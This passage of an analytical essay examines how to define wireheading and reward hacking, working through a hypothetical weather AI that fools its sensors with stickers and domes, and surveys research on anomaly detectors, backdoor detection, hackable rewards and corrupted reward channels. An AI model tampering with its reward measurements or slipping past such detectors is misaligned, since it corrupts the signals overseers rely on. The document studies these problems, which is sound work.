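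In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. This change of policy is evidence that the mouse's choice is a decision and the cheese is an objective.

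The office could study the weather AI in the same way by altering the camera so that a sticker gave a reading of zero, retraining the AI and seeing whether it still used stickers. Retraining is necessary because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a policy generally won't adapt to such a change once its training has finished. If the AI gave up stickers after retraining, that would be good evidence that training had led it to use them for their effect on the reading.

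The experimenter still has to decide which variables to test. In *discovering agents*, an online discussion of the paper, Roman Leventov objected that the choice of variables for the main diagram is arbitrary. A co-author of the paper, answering a question about the amount of computation required, suggested merging variables to reduce it. He expected that this wouldn't hide whether a system contained an agent, but acknowledged that it could change which variables were identified as decisions or objectives. If the office merged the sky and the lens into one variable called "conditions on the roof", the diagram would no longer show the route through the lens.

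Even a fixed diagram can mislead, because two readers could accept the same nodes and arrows and reach opposite conclusions about a system's safety. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that is rewarded for clicks on the posts it recommends, which gives it a reason to manipulate its users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts, so that no path to the reward runs through the users' changed opinions. Kenton and colleagues, quoted in the online discussion, reply that if the model learned from past clicks, a change in how people react to posts would change its predictions. The system could then adapt to how easily it can influence people. *Agent Incentives* had warned that the model must predict what the original user would click, but nothing in its diagram enforces this.

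Mistakes of this kind are about what affects what, so experiments can correct them. But experiments can't determine which arrows should be red, because Majha and colleagues colour an arrow red when the designers didn't intend the influence. Retraining the weather AI, however often, wouldn't reveal what the office intended. Even the office would find it hard to colour the arrow from the action to the camera's lens, because it would have to be green when the AI wipes the lens and red when the AI covers it.

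## Definitions by loss of accuracy or departure from normal working

Perhaps an AI wireheads when it makes its measurement less accurate. The weather office could then judge the AI by what the camera now reports instead of by how the AI reached the lens. This would count the sticker as wireheading, since it makes the reading wrong, but not wiping the lens, which makes the reading correct. Two other proposals also try to avoid referring to a goal. One compares how a system works now with how it worked in a sample that people trust, and the other is based on what a sensor was selected or designed to do.

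### Accurate about what?

The size of the error is a poor test. With a dirty lens the camera reads 20 points too low, and with the sticker it reads 20 points too high. If the AI uses the sticker and also disperses some cloud, the true figure is 90 and the reading is 100, so the error is half what it was before the AI touched the camera. But with the sticker on, the reading no longer depends on the sky and would be 100 even in a thunderstorm, whereas the reading from a dirty lens still rises and falls with the amount of clear sky.

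Both tests compare the reading with some quantity, which metrologists, who study measurement, call the measurand. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the field's standard dictionary, the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*. Its third edition defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". The second edition had called it the "particular quantity subject to measurement", with no mention of intention. JCGM explains in a note that the quantity somebody measures may differ from the one they meant to measure, and that distinguishing the two often makes it possible to correct the result.

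One of its examples is a voltmeter connected to a battery. The meter draws a little current, which can lower the voltage it measures. Suppose the battery gives 1.5 volts when nothing is connected and has an internal resistance of 10 ohms. A voltmeter with a resistance of 90 ohms will show 1.5 × 90/100 = 1.35 volts, which is the correct voltage for the battery with the meter attached. If the engineer wanted the voltage with nothing attached, the reading is 0.15 volts too low, and she can correct it by multiplying by 100/90.

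The same applies to a barometer under a small dome. Suppose the pressure of the open atmosphere is 1,010 hectopascals, but the AI has pumped the dome up to 1,020 and the barometer reads 1,020. On a literal reading of the second edition, the quantity subject to measurement is the pressure of the air in the dome, so the barometer has no error. Under the third edition's definition, it reads 10 hectopascals too high, because the office intended to measure the pressure of the atmosphere.

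The 2026 draft of the fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* defines error and accuracy by comparison with a reference value, and treats the true value as one kind of reference value. This makes the definitions more general, but someone still has to choose a reference value for the atmosphere rather than for the dome.

Psychologists have a harder version of this problem, because they can't check an intelligence test against a better instrument in a laboratory. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, explains that a test can therefore fail either because the attribute doesn't exist or because it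 exists but doesn't cause the variation in scores.

This condition gives the right answer for the sticker, because changes in the sky no longer cause changes in the reading. It also doesn't refer to anyone's intentions. But it applies only to a test paired with an attribute. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three psychologists, makes this explicit by defining what it means for test X to be valid for attribute Y. The domed barometer, for example, is valid for the pressure in the dome but not for the pressure outside.

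The causal facts also don't determine a single attribute that each instrument measures. Mercury expands when it gets warmer, so the height of the column in a mercury barometer varies with temperature as well as pressure. By the 2004 definition, the barometer is a valid test of both. The office can use physics to find out everything its barometer responds to, but it has to decide which of these it wants to measure.

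The causal condition also misses some kinds of tampering. Suppose the weather AI adds 20 to every reading. Changes in pressure still cause changes in the readings, so the barometers remain valid in the sense of Borsboom and colleagues. To detect this tampering, we have to use the size of the error again, which was misleading in the case of the sticker. A workable test would need both conditions, and both require a measured quantity.

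### A wrong reading or a changed world

An unusual reading may come from a faulty instrument or from a real change in the thing it measures. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) presents a way to tell these apart. In its example, an odd pressure reading in an industrial plant may come from a faulty sensor, which needs recalibrating, or from a change in the process, which may need an operator to step in.

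Their model gives each variable a true value, which nobody observes directly, and a readout. Let L be the true value and R the readout. A mechanistic anomaly replaces the process that normally produces the true value:

L = (1 − Z) *f*(P, U) + Z M

Here P stands for the true values of the variable's causes, U for random noise, and *f* for the normal process that turns them into L. Z is usually 0, and then L = *f*(P, U). When the process breaks down, Z is 1 and L takes a value M that is unrelated to its usual causes.

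A measurement anomaly replaces only the readout:

R = (1 − W) L + W E

W is also usually 0, so the readout equals the true value. When the measurement fails, W is 1 and the readout becomes some unrelated number E, while L does not change.

We can tell a measurement anomaly from a mechanistic anomaly by its effects. A measurement anomaly changes only one number in the records, because nothing in the model depends on R. A mechanistic anomaly may spread to other variables, because they can depend on L.

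Suppose the weather AI raises the pressure with pumps, and the office also records the boiling point of water in kettles around the country. Pumping raises the pressure, and every extra ten hectopascals raises the boiling point by about 0.3 °C. One day the barometers show ten hectopascals more than the pumps could have produced. If the kettles are boiling 0.3 °C hotter, the pressure has probably risen for some other reason. If they are boiling at the usual temperature, the barometer reading matches neither the pumping nor the boiling point. One faulty pressure measurement would explain both mismatches. The alternative is that the pressure rose for some other reason and, on the same day, stopped affecting the boiling point. If each kind of fault occurs independently in one record in a hundred, two specific faults occur together in only one record in ten thousand. Suhr and colleagues use this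 kind of reasoning to favour explanations with fewer faults.

Now suppose the barometers read high because the AI has built domes over them. The kettles outside boil at the usual temperature, so the domes have caused a measurement anomaly. But a kettle placed inside a dome boils at a higher temperature, because the air pressure there is higher. If L is the pressure of the air around the barometer, the domes have caused a mechanistic anomaly, and the readout is correct. The method therefore gives opposite results for the same domes, and both are correct. The office has to decide what L is and which kettles belong in the diagram before running the method.

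The method depends on having something to check, and a variable with no descendants in the diagram affects nothing else in it. The pressure would be such a variable if the office kept no records of kettles. Suhr and colleagues show that, for such a variable, the two kinds of anomaly produce exactly the same data if M and E follow the same probability distribution. Even with unlimited data of this kind, we could learn only how often at least one of them occurs. For example, if the process fails 2 percent of the time and the measurement independently fails 3 percent of the time, the readout is anomalous in 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.94 percent of records. A process that fails 4.94 percent of the time, with a perfect barometer, would give the same records.

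They turned the model into an algorithm and ran it on 5,000 taxi trips in New York. One record gave a distance of 9.4 miles for a trip that lasted about 12 seconds, cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. The algorithm classed the distance as a measurement error, which is surely right, since the taxi would have had to travel at more than three times the speed of sound. The mechanistic anomalies included a trip of less than a minute with a fare of $220 and a recorded distance of zero, which may have been fraud, and a 1.8-mile trip that cost $52, which was the flat fare for trips to or from Kennedy airport. The algorithm correctly flagged both fares as the product of an unusual process, but it could not distinguish possible fraud from an ordinary pricing rule.

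The results on test data were more mixed. Given the correct diagram, the algorithm traced 90 percent of medium-strength faults in a physical test rig to the right variable. It and all its competitors did poorly on weaker faults in a protein dataset.

An AI that tampers with its own reward breaks several of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that a readout affects nothing else in the system, and Suhr and colleagues point out that this fails if a recorded value feeds back into it. A reward always feeds back, because the AI learns from it. The model also assumes that most records are free of anomalies, but an AI that has found a good trick will use it constantly, making most of its records anomalous. It further assumes that an anomalous value is unrelated to the variable's normal causes, which is true of the sticker but not of an AI that adds 20 to the true pressure. The algorithm tolerated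 several such violations in tests, though its performance can suffer when the model is badly wrong.

Loss of accuracy alone can't define wireheading, since the barometer also lost accuracy when the maintenance robot knocked it by accident. A definition based on accuracy replaces the goal with the measured quantity, and it still has to include the agent's reason for acting.

### Departures from normal working

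Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a system has produced in an unusual way, even if the outputs themselves look fine. It relies on a sample of trusted cases rather than on the intended goal. Whatever process produced the outputs in the sample counts as normal, and a detector flags any later output that seems to come from a different process.

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows about the world. In his example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and an AI predicts what the camera will show. Engineers first collect images from times when nobody could have tampered with the camera, then look for the reason the diamond always appears to be there, which should be that it is there. When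 the AI predicts another picture of a safe diamond, the engineers test whether the same reason still explains the prediction, which it won't if a thief has replaced the diamond with a photograph.

The weather office could do the same. For a month it posts a guard beside every barometer and finds that the readings are high because atmospheric pressure is high. If the AI later builds domes, the readings are high for a different reason, and the detector should flag them without the office having to say whether it wants high pressure.

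Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a detector on models that they had trained to make systematic mistakes. Each model answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and wrongly when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the name "Bob" made the model accept sums whose first digit was one too high. The detector was trained only on the model's internal activity on easy questions with Alice's name. It scored each new case by its distance from those examples, allowing for how much they normally varied. Bob's hard questions scored higher than Alice's hard questions about 95 percent of the time.

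That is a good result, but it doesn't show that Alice's hard questions looked normal. Suppose the easy questions average 10 on some internal measure, with a standard deviation of 2. If Alice's hard questions score 16 and Bob's score 20, they lie three and five standard deviations from the average. The detector always ranks Bob's above Alice's, so it separates them perfectly. Yet an engineer who flags everything more than two standard deviations from the average will flag Alice's correct answers to the hard questions along with Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it may be difficult to choose a threshold that treats truthful answers to hard questions as normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), a later study of such models, found that detectors worked well on only some of the tasks.

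Another method has the same difficulty with novelty. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a network's parameters and record how each change affects its performance on a new input and on trusted ones. If performance on the new input rises and falls with performance on the trusted inputs, the network is probably handling them in the same way. The method was very good at detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network behave as an attacker chose. Preliminary evidence suggests it also detects images unlike any in the trusted sample. A security team may want to detect such images, but they need not involve any tampering.

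In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver objected that in the most important cases we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. For example, we may want a safe cure for cancer rather than a diamond that stays where it is. If the cure works in a way that no earlier treatment did, a detector trained on earlier treatments would probably flag it.

How serious this is depends on how much detail goes into the normal reason. Suppose the weather AI finds a way to raise the atmosphere's pressure without pumps. If the normal reason for high readings is "the pumps raised the pressure and the barometers showed it", the new method is an anomaly. If it is "the pressure was high and the barometers showed it", the new method is normal and only the domes are an anomaly. The office clearly needs the second description, but the guarded month fits both equally well. The office prefers the second because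 it cares about the pressure and not the pumps, which means it has chosen a measured quantity.

The trusted sample can also be wrong. If the AI had put the sticker over the roof camera's lens before the office collected its sample, the sticker would be part of normal working, and removing it would set off the detector. Christiano's proposal avoids this by requiring a sample without tampering, but somebody has to know what tampering is to meet that requirement.

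These objections matter less if the detector is only meant to flag unusual processes for closer examination, as Keenan and colleagues describe it. False alarms then waste time but do no other harm. A definition, however, has to settle whether something is wireheading, and "produced in an unusual way" would wrongly include the new cure.

### What the sensor is there for

Something can work in the usual way and still not work properly. If every barometer in the country had been under a dome for ten years, high readings would be normal, but we would still want to say something was wrong with them. The philosophers Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan developed accounts of function that allow for this, because their accounts base a thing's function on how it came to be there, not on how such things usually behave.

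Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of its being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the function. Millikan developed a related theory in the 1980s, in which a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things that did something useful, and it exists partly because they did it. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilisation is still their function, because earlier sperm that fertilised eggs led to the production of more sperm.

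Defining a sensor's function by its history seems a promising basis for a goal-free definition of wireheading. We could say that an agent wireheads when it raises a readout by stopping a sensor from doing what it was selected or designed to do. That function depends on which past effects explain why the sensor exists, which is a historical fact even if nobody now cares what the sensor shows. Burgess's objection that evolution has no purposes doesn't apply directly, since Millikan's theory requires only a record of copying and survival.

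It is hard to say what the history was selecting for. In a well-known example, a frog snaps its tongue at any small dark thing that moves, including pellets that an experimenter throws. We could say that its eyes evolved to detect flies, and so fail when it swallows a pellet, or that they evolved to detect small dark moving things, and so work perfectly. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were usually food, so selection favoured both kinds of detection. Similarly, until the AI built its domes, the air around a barometer had much the same pressure as the atmosphere nearby, so barometers that measured one also measured the other.

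Millikan determines what the frog's signal is about by looking at how the rest of the animal uses it. Frogs survived because their stomachs received food, not because they received small dark things, so the signal is about food. Likewise, we could say that offices kept buying barometers because the readings helped them forecast the weather outside, so the readings are about the atmosphere. This seems right. But survival settles what counts as success for the frog, whereas for the office we have to ask what it found useful. We are then relying on the office's needs again, though as a fact about the past.

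Intentions come back in even sooner with designed sensors. A completely new type of camera has no ancestors to give it a function, but on Millikan's account its function can come from its maker's intention.

Other cases show that using history to determine function can give the wrong answer. Christopher Boorse objected to Wright with the case of a researcher whose gas hose springs a leak. The escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it, so the leak persists because it releases gas. Wright's formula implies that releasing gas is the leak's function. A barometer stuck at a reassuring value could acquire a function in the same way if the technician never visits because nothing seems wrong.

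Something can also be a good sensor without any suitable history. Air flows out of some caves when the pressure outside falls and into them when it rises. Suppose a forecaster notices this and starts watching a ribbon at the mouth of such a cave, and the weather AI learns to fool her by blowing on the ribbon with a fan. The AI has clearly taken over her measurement. But nobody designed the cave, and it isn't there because it indicates pressure. We could say it acquired a function when she began to use it, but then its function comes from her present use.

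The AI also has a history of selection. If it built domes during training and was rewarded for the high readings, training preserved the habit because domes raise readings. By Wright's formula, the habit's function is to raise readings, and the AI does this perfectly. So on an account based on history, we can say that the barometers fail to perform their function, but not that the AI does, unless we add that the engineers designed the training to produce something else.

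### Naming a quantity and wanting an outcome

All of these proposals require someone to settle first what the readings are supposed to measure. The word "intended" in metrology's definition does not support Armstrong's argument, because someone can intend to measure the pressure without intending to raise it.

To state a goal for the pressure, the office has to say which levels it prefers. If it distinguishes only low, normal and high, it can rank them in six ways without ties, and each ranking is a different goal. All six concern the same measured quantity, so naming the quantity doesn't rule out any of them. A farmer who wants dry weather may prefer high pressure, and a reservoir manager may prefer low pressure because it tends to bring rain. They can still agree that a barometer under a dome is not measuring atmospheric pressure, and so can a bookmaker who takes bets on tomorrow's pressure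 and has balanced his books so that he has no preference.

One could object that people's goals still influence which quantity they choose to measure, and JCGM's other example supports this. A one-metre steel rod lies in a room at 23 °C, but the measurand is its length at 20 °C. A metre of steel grows by about 12 micrometres per degree, so the rod is about 36 micrometres longer there than at 20 °C. Neither length is more real than the other. Engineers use a standard temperature because they want parts from different workshops to fit together. But once they have agreed on it, a seller who hopes the rod is long and a buyer who hopes it is short can apply the same correction without knowing why the engineers chose that temperature.

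It is harder to say how accurate a reading has to be without referring to a purpose. Near sea level, the pressure falls by about one hectopascal for every eight metres of height. A barometer that has drifted by one hectopascal is accurate enough for a farmer who wants to know whether rain is coming, but a pilot who used it to set an altimeter would misjudge the aircraft's height by about eight metres. So whether the barometer still tracks the pressure "as it should" can depend on what the user needs the reading for, though not on whether she would like the pressure to rise.

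The distinction fails for quantities that already contain a value judgement. If the tester's button is supposed to measure good behaviour, the builders have stated most of their goal by naming the quantity. The same is true if people's ratings of an AI's answers are supposed to measure how good the answers are. By contrast, we can fully describe the number of packed boxes or the air pressure without saying whether more would be better.

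For quantities of that kind, choosing what to measure commits us to less than choosing a goal does, but we also learn less about the agent. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent may keep its observations accurate and still produce weather that nobody wanted. When the weather AI builds its domes, the farmer and the reservoir manager can agree that it has taken over the measurement, but only the farmer can complain that it hasn't raised the pressure, because the reservoir manager never wanted high pressure and has lost only a reliable reading.

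## Whether the true objective can be read off the data

Suppose a stranger finds the complete records of the weather office, which list everything the AI did, every barometer reading and the real atmospheric pressure each day. She can see that the readings stopped tracking the pressure when the domes went up, but the records don't include what anyone wanted. She can't apply any of the four standards by which we judged the rat without knowing whether the AI was supposed to raise the pressure or the readings. Several results about reward functions imply that she needs an assumption from outside the records to work that out. How serious this problem is depends on how easily she can justify such an assumption.

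### Two rewards that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare reward functions by how they rank policies. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

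J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises one total and lowers the other. Suppose the weather AI has only two policies and we can reward it for either the real pressure or the readings.

| Policy | Total reward for real pressure | Total reward for readings |
|---|---|---|
| Run the pumps | 4 | 4 |
| Build small domes | 0 | 10 |

Switching from pumps to domes lowers the first total by 4 and raises the second by 6, so the two rewards are hackable. If the office wants high pressure and uses the readings as a proxy, building domes is the hack. But suppose the office has entered a contest for the highest average reading, and trains its AI on the real pressure because it expects the readings to rise with it. Then running the pumps is the hack, because it earns more of the proxy and less of what the office wants. The numbers in the table are the same in both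 cases. Only the labels "true" and "proxy" are swapped, and the stranger's records don't include those labels.

The definition itself has this symmetry, since swapping π and π′ has the same effect as swapping the two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call it counter-intuitive, because they set out to study what happens when somebody optimises a proxy. They considered looking only at sequences of policies that keep increasing the proxy, but this is equivalent, because π followed by π′ is already such a sequence.

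They also define an asymmetric relation. One reward function simplifies another if it gives equal value to some policies that the other ranks differently, and otherwise keeps the same ranking. Knowing which function is simpler wouldn't help the stranger identify the true objective either, because the simpler one might be a rough proxy for a detailed goal, or the more detailed one might reward things that nobody cares about.

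Like Goodhart's law, hackability covers much more than wireheading, including the case of the carbon dioxide and the harvest. Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking and think the line between tampering and gaming is somewhat imprecise. They point out that a reward function could in principle penalise every kind of tampering, provided the environment's state includes the effects of the tampering.

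### How rarely two rewards agree

Some simplified rewards are harmless. In an example from the same paper, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, that reward and her true values are unhackable, because they never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. If she rewards it only for the attic, they are hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone, which is worth 1 to her, to cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2.

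The paper's main theorem rules out the harmless cases when the agent can choose from a wide enough range of policies. It assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if it gives them all the same total reward, and two reward functions are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies in the same order. The theorem states that if the set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it. Roughly, a set of policies is open if changing the action probabilities of any policy in it slightly always gives another policy in the set. The theorem applies to the set of all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, because that set contains an open set. It still applies when the set is limited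 to those policies whose total reward is within some fixed distance of the best.

To see why, suppose a weather AI can divide its day as it likes between pumping, building domes and sitting idle. An hour of pumping adds 1 to both the pressure total and the readings total. An hour of building domes adds 0.1 to the readings total and nothing to the pressure total. If the AI pumps for three minutes less and spends an idle hour building domes, the pressure total falls by 0.05 and the readings total rises by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. However little the domes add to the readings, the AI can make a trade like this if it can cut its pumping by a small enough amount.

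The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues claimed that if at least two policies in the set differ in their visit counts, then for every reward function there is another that is non-trivial and unhackable with respect to it, but not equivalent to it. A policy's visit counts measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim by adding the condition that the visit counts do not all lie on a single line.

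The correction matters for our table because the table has only two policies, and two points always lie on a line. Any two non-trivial rewards then either rank the policies in the same order, which makes the rewards equivalent, or in opposite orders, which makes them hackable. With three policies, two rewards can be neither equivalent nor hackable. Suppose the AI can sit idle all day, pump for ten hours, or pump for ten hours and then work on the domes for ten. The pressure totals are 0, 10 and 10, and the readings totals are 0, 10 and 11. The rewards aren't equivalent, since only the readings distinguish the last two policies, but they never rank two policies in opposite orders.

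The usual complaint about this definition is that it is too strict, and Skalse and colleagues accept that it arguably is. Two rewards count as hackable even if they disagree only about policies that no agent would ever find. In their example, an agent learns to wash dishes. Solving climate change would score badly on dishes and very well by human values, so the two rewards are hackable, but the agent is very unlikely to stumble on that policy. Nearly every pair of rewards is hackable for an agent with enough freedom, so the stranger learns very little from finding out that a particular pair is.

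### Adding a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that people choose a proxy because it seems to work for some familiar range of behaviour. They therefore start with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function is a proxy for the true reward if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

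In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward penalises total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when an algorithm optimised the proxy, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

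The correlation requirement excludes cases that intuitively aren't hacking. If an engineer gets a sign wrong and rewards the opposite of what she wants, the agent will do badly by her standard, but Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it hasn't hacked a proxy, because the reward was never a reasonable proxy.

To apply this definition to the table, suppose that before the AI arrived, the office's staff pumped a little each day, which earned a total of 2 on each measure, and the readings rose and fell with the pressure. If the pressure is the true reward, an AI optimised for readings builds domes and earns 0, which is less than 2, so it has hacked its reward. If the readings are the true reward, an AI optimised for pressure runs the pumps and earns 4, which is more than 2, so it hasn't. The definition removes the symmetry, at least for these numbers.

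The stranger still can't tell which reward is true, though, because the correlation is the same whichever function she calls the proxy. The AI that built the domes fails under one labelling and succeeds under the other. With other numbers, there can be hacking under both labellings. If hard pumping shook the barometers so badly that the readings total fell to 1, an AI optimised for pressure would also do worse than the staff on the measure it wasn't optimised for.

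Because the AI is compared with the base policy, some wireheading doesn't count as reward hacking. If the AI builds its domes and keeps up the staff's light pumping, the pressure total stays at 2 while the readings total goes to 10. The AI has taken over the barometers, but by this definition it hasn't hacked its reward, because the office is no worse off than before. The definition is a reasonable test of whether training the AI did any harm, but a poor test of whether the readings still reflect the pressure.

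Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five simulated environments, and in each one the optimised policy earned less true reward than the base policy. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the true reward fell from about −72,600 to −599,000. They could calculate this because they had supplied the true reward themselves. For the environment with a language model, they used a large model of human preferences as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They didn't train a policy on the large model because they found that with enough optimisation a policy could hack that one too, so the "true" reward in this environment was itself only a better proxy.

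### Rewards from a corrupted channel

An AI that learns from reward usually sees only the number its measurement channel produces. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) model this by giving each state a true reward and a corruption function that converts it into the reward the agent observes. They ask whether an agent can learn to achieve high true reward.

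If any true reward and any corruption are possible, it can't. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes to compensate. Suppose the weather AI might be in either of two countries:

| | Observed reward, both countries | True reward, country A | True reward, country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
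| Building domes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In country A, the reward for domes is corrupt. In country B, the office wants domes, and the observed reward for pumping is slightly too high. The AI sees the same numbers in both countries, so it will behave the same way.

Over 100 days, an AI that always pumps earns 60 in country A, the most possible there, but 40 in country B, where it could have earned 100. An AI that always builds domes earns 0 in A and 100 in B. Each therefore earns 60 less than the best policy in one of the countries. An AI that divides its time equally earns 30 in A and 70 in B, losing 30 in each, and no other division loses less than 30 in both. The general theorem has the same form. If rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy.

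An obvious objection to the theorem is that nobody thinks every kind of corruption is possible. Everitt and colleagues agree that the theorem isn't surprising, because its assumptions leave no connection between the observed reward and the true one. Likewise, in the earlier barometer case, no other record depended on the pressure, so a faulty process and a faulty barometer could produce the same data. The interesting question is how much we have to assume before the agent can learn.

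Limiting corruption isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues consider environments in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, good states are plentiful, and only a few states are corrupt. An agent that tries to maximise the *true* reward, using what it observes only as evidence, can still do almost as badly as possible. With 100 risky states, of which at most two are corrupt, its long-run loss can reach 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. The agent settles in the state that looks best, and if that state is corrupt, nothing it observes there will reveal the problem.

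A second source of information does help. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so its only evidence about a corrupt state's reward comes from that state. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can also receive reports about a state from other states. Each state needs either a report from a state known to be safe or reports from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. For example, if at most one weather station could be corrupt, three stations that all report on the domes are enough, because at least two of them must be right.

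This is a real gain, and the assumption is modest if the stations' faults are unrelated. But "right" means agreeing with the true reward. If the office cares about harvests and every station reports pressure, their reports will match and the majority will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without further assumptions an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. So somebody has to know which reports deserve trust. This is less than knowing the true reward of every state, since the office can vouch for its own laboratory without working out how good every possible kind of weather would be.

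### Inferring what people want from what they do

The stranger might learn more by studying the people in the office, who hired the AI, installed the barometers and presumably reacted when the domes went up. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how much of a person's reward function we can infer from her behaviour. Stuart Armstrong later argued that wireheading depends on a goal.

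Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces the person's behaviour. Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

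Suppose the director of the weather office orders the pumps on every morning. She may want high pressure and be good at getting it, or want low pressure and always choose the worst available means. She may want nothing and give the order from habit. She may also care only about giving the order, which resembles the last-resort utility function of 1 for whatever an agent brings about. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all four predict the same orders in every situation.

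The natural reply is that the explanation in which she wants low pressure is absurdly contrived, and that we should prefer simple explanations. The paper is mainly an attempt to refute this reply. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Let *p* be a sensible planner and *R* a sensible reward function. Define the reversed planner −*p* as one that does with any reward what *p* would do with its opposite. Then

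−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*),

so the reversed planner with the reversed reward produces exactly the same behaviour. A program for one explanation becomes a program for the other with two changes of sign, so their lengths are nearly equal.

The explanation from habit does even better. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the director's behaviour, because running its planner on its reward function produces that behaviour. A program that just lists the behaviour and assigns her no wants is therefore close to the shortest possible. A realistic account of a person needs more information, because it has to specify her biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number she has just seen affects the price she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects the price she will pay for wine less.

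This argument has two weak points. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their result is false in some languages. They exclude these by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which operations like changing a sign are short. Second, they only conjecture, with informal support, that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones.

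Explanations of nearly equal length can still differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program, so if reversing the signs adds ten bits, the sensible explanation is about a thousand times more probable than its opposite. But this requires a programming language in which the sensible explanation is shorter, and choosing such a language would amount to assuming in advance that people tend to pursue what they want.

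Perhaps we should just assume that. People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions", which they can't have learned from observation alone. The stranger can use these assumptions too. If the office spread barometers over the whole country and published forecasts for farmers, she will conclude that it cared about the atmosphere, and she will very probably be right. The theorem shows that her conclusion rests on more than the records, but this doesn't make it doubtful.

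*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents an algorithm that uses human feedback to correct a flawed proxy reward. A person compares what the trained agent does with what a reference policy does, and the algorithm uses her answers to correct the proxy. This relies on the assumption that she usually prefers the course of events with the higher true reward. If one is better by 2, she is assumed to choose it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 percent. Someone who wanted the opposite and usually chose what she liked less would give the same answers with the same probabilities, so only the assumption about how people choose rules her out.

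Even then, the person's answers don't determine how to correct the proxy. If the person prefers the pumps to the domes and the proxy disagrees, the algorithm can raise the reward for pumping or lower the reward for domes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make it favour lowering, because most proxies in known cases of reward hacking set rewards too high. The method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the researchers generated the preferences from the same formula that the algorithm assumes, so the experiments don't test whether people choose that way.

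### The message and what it refers to

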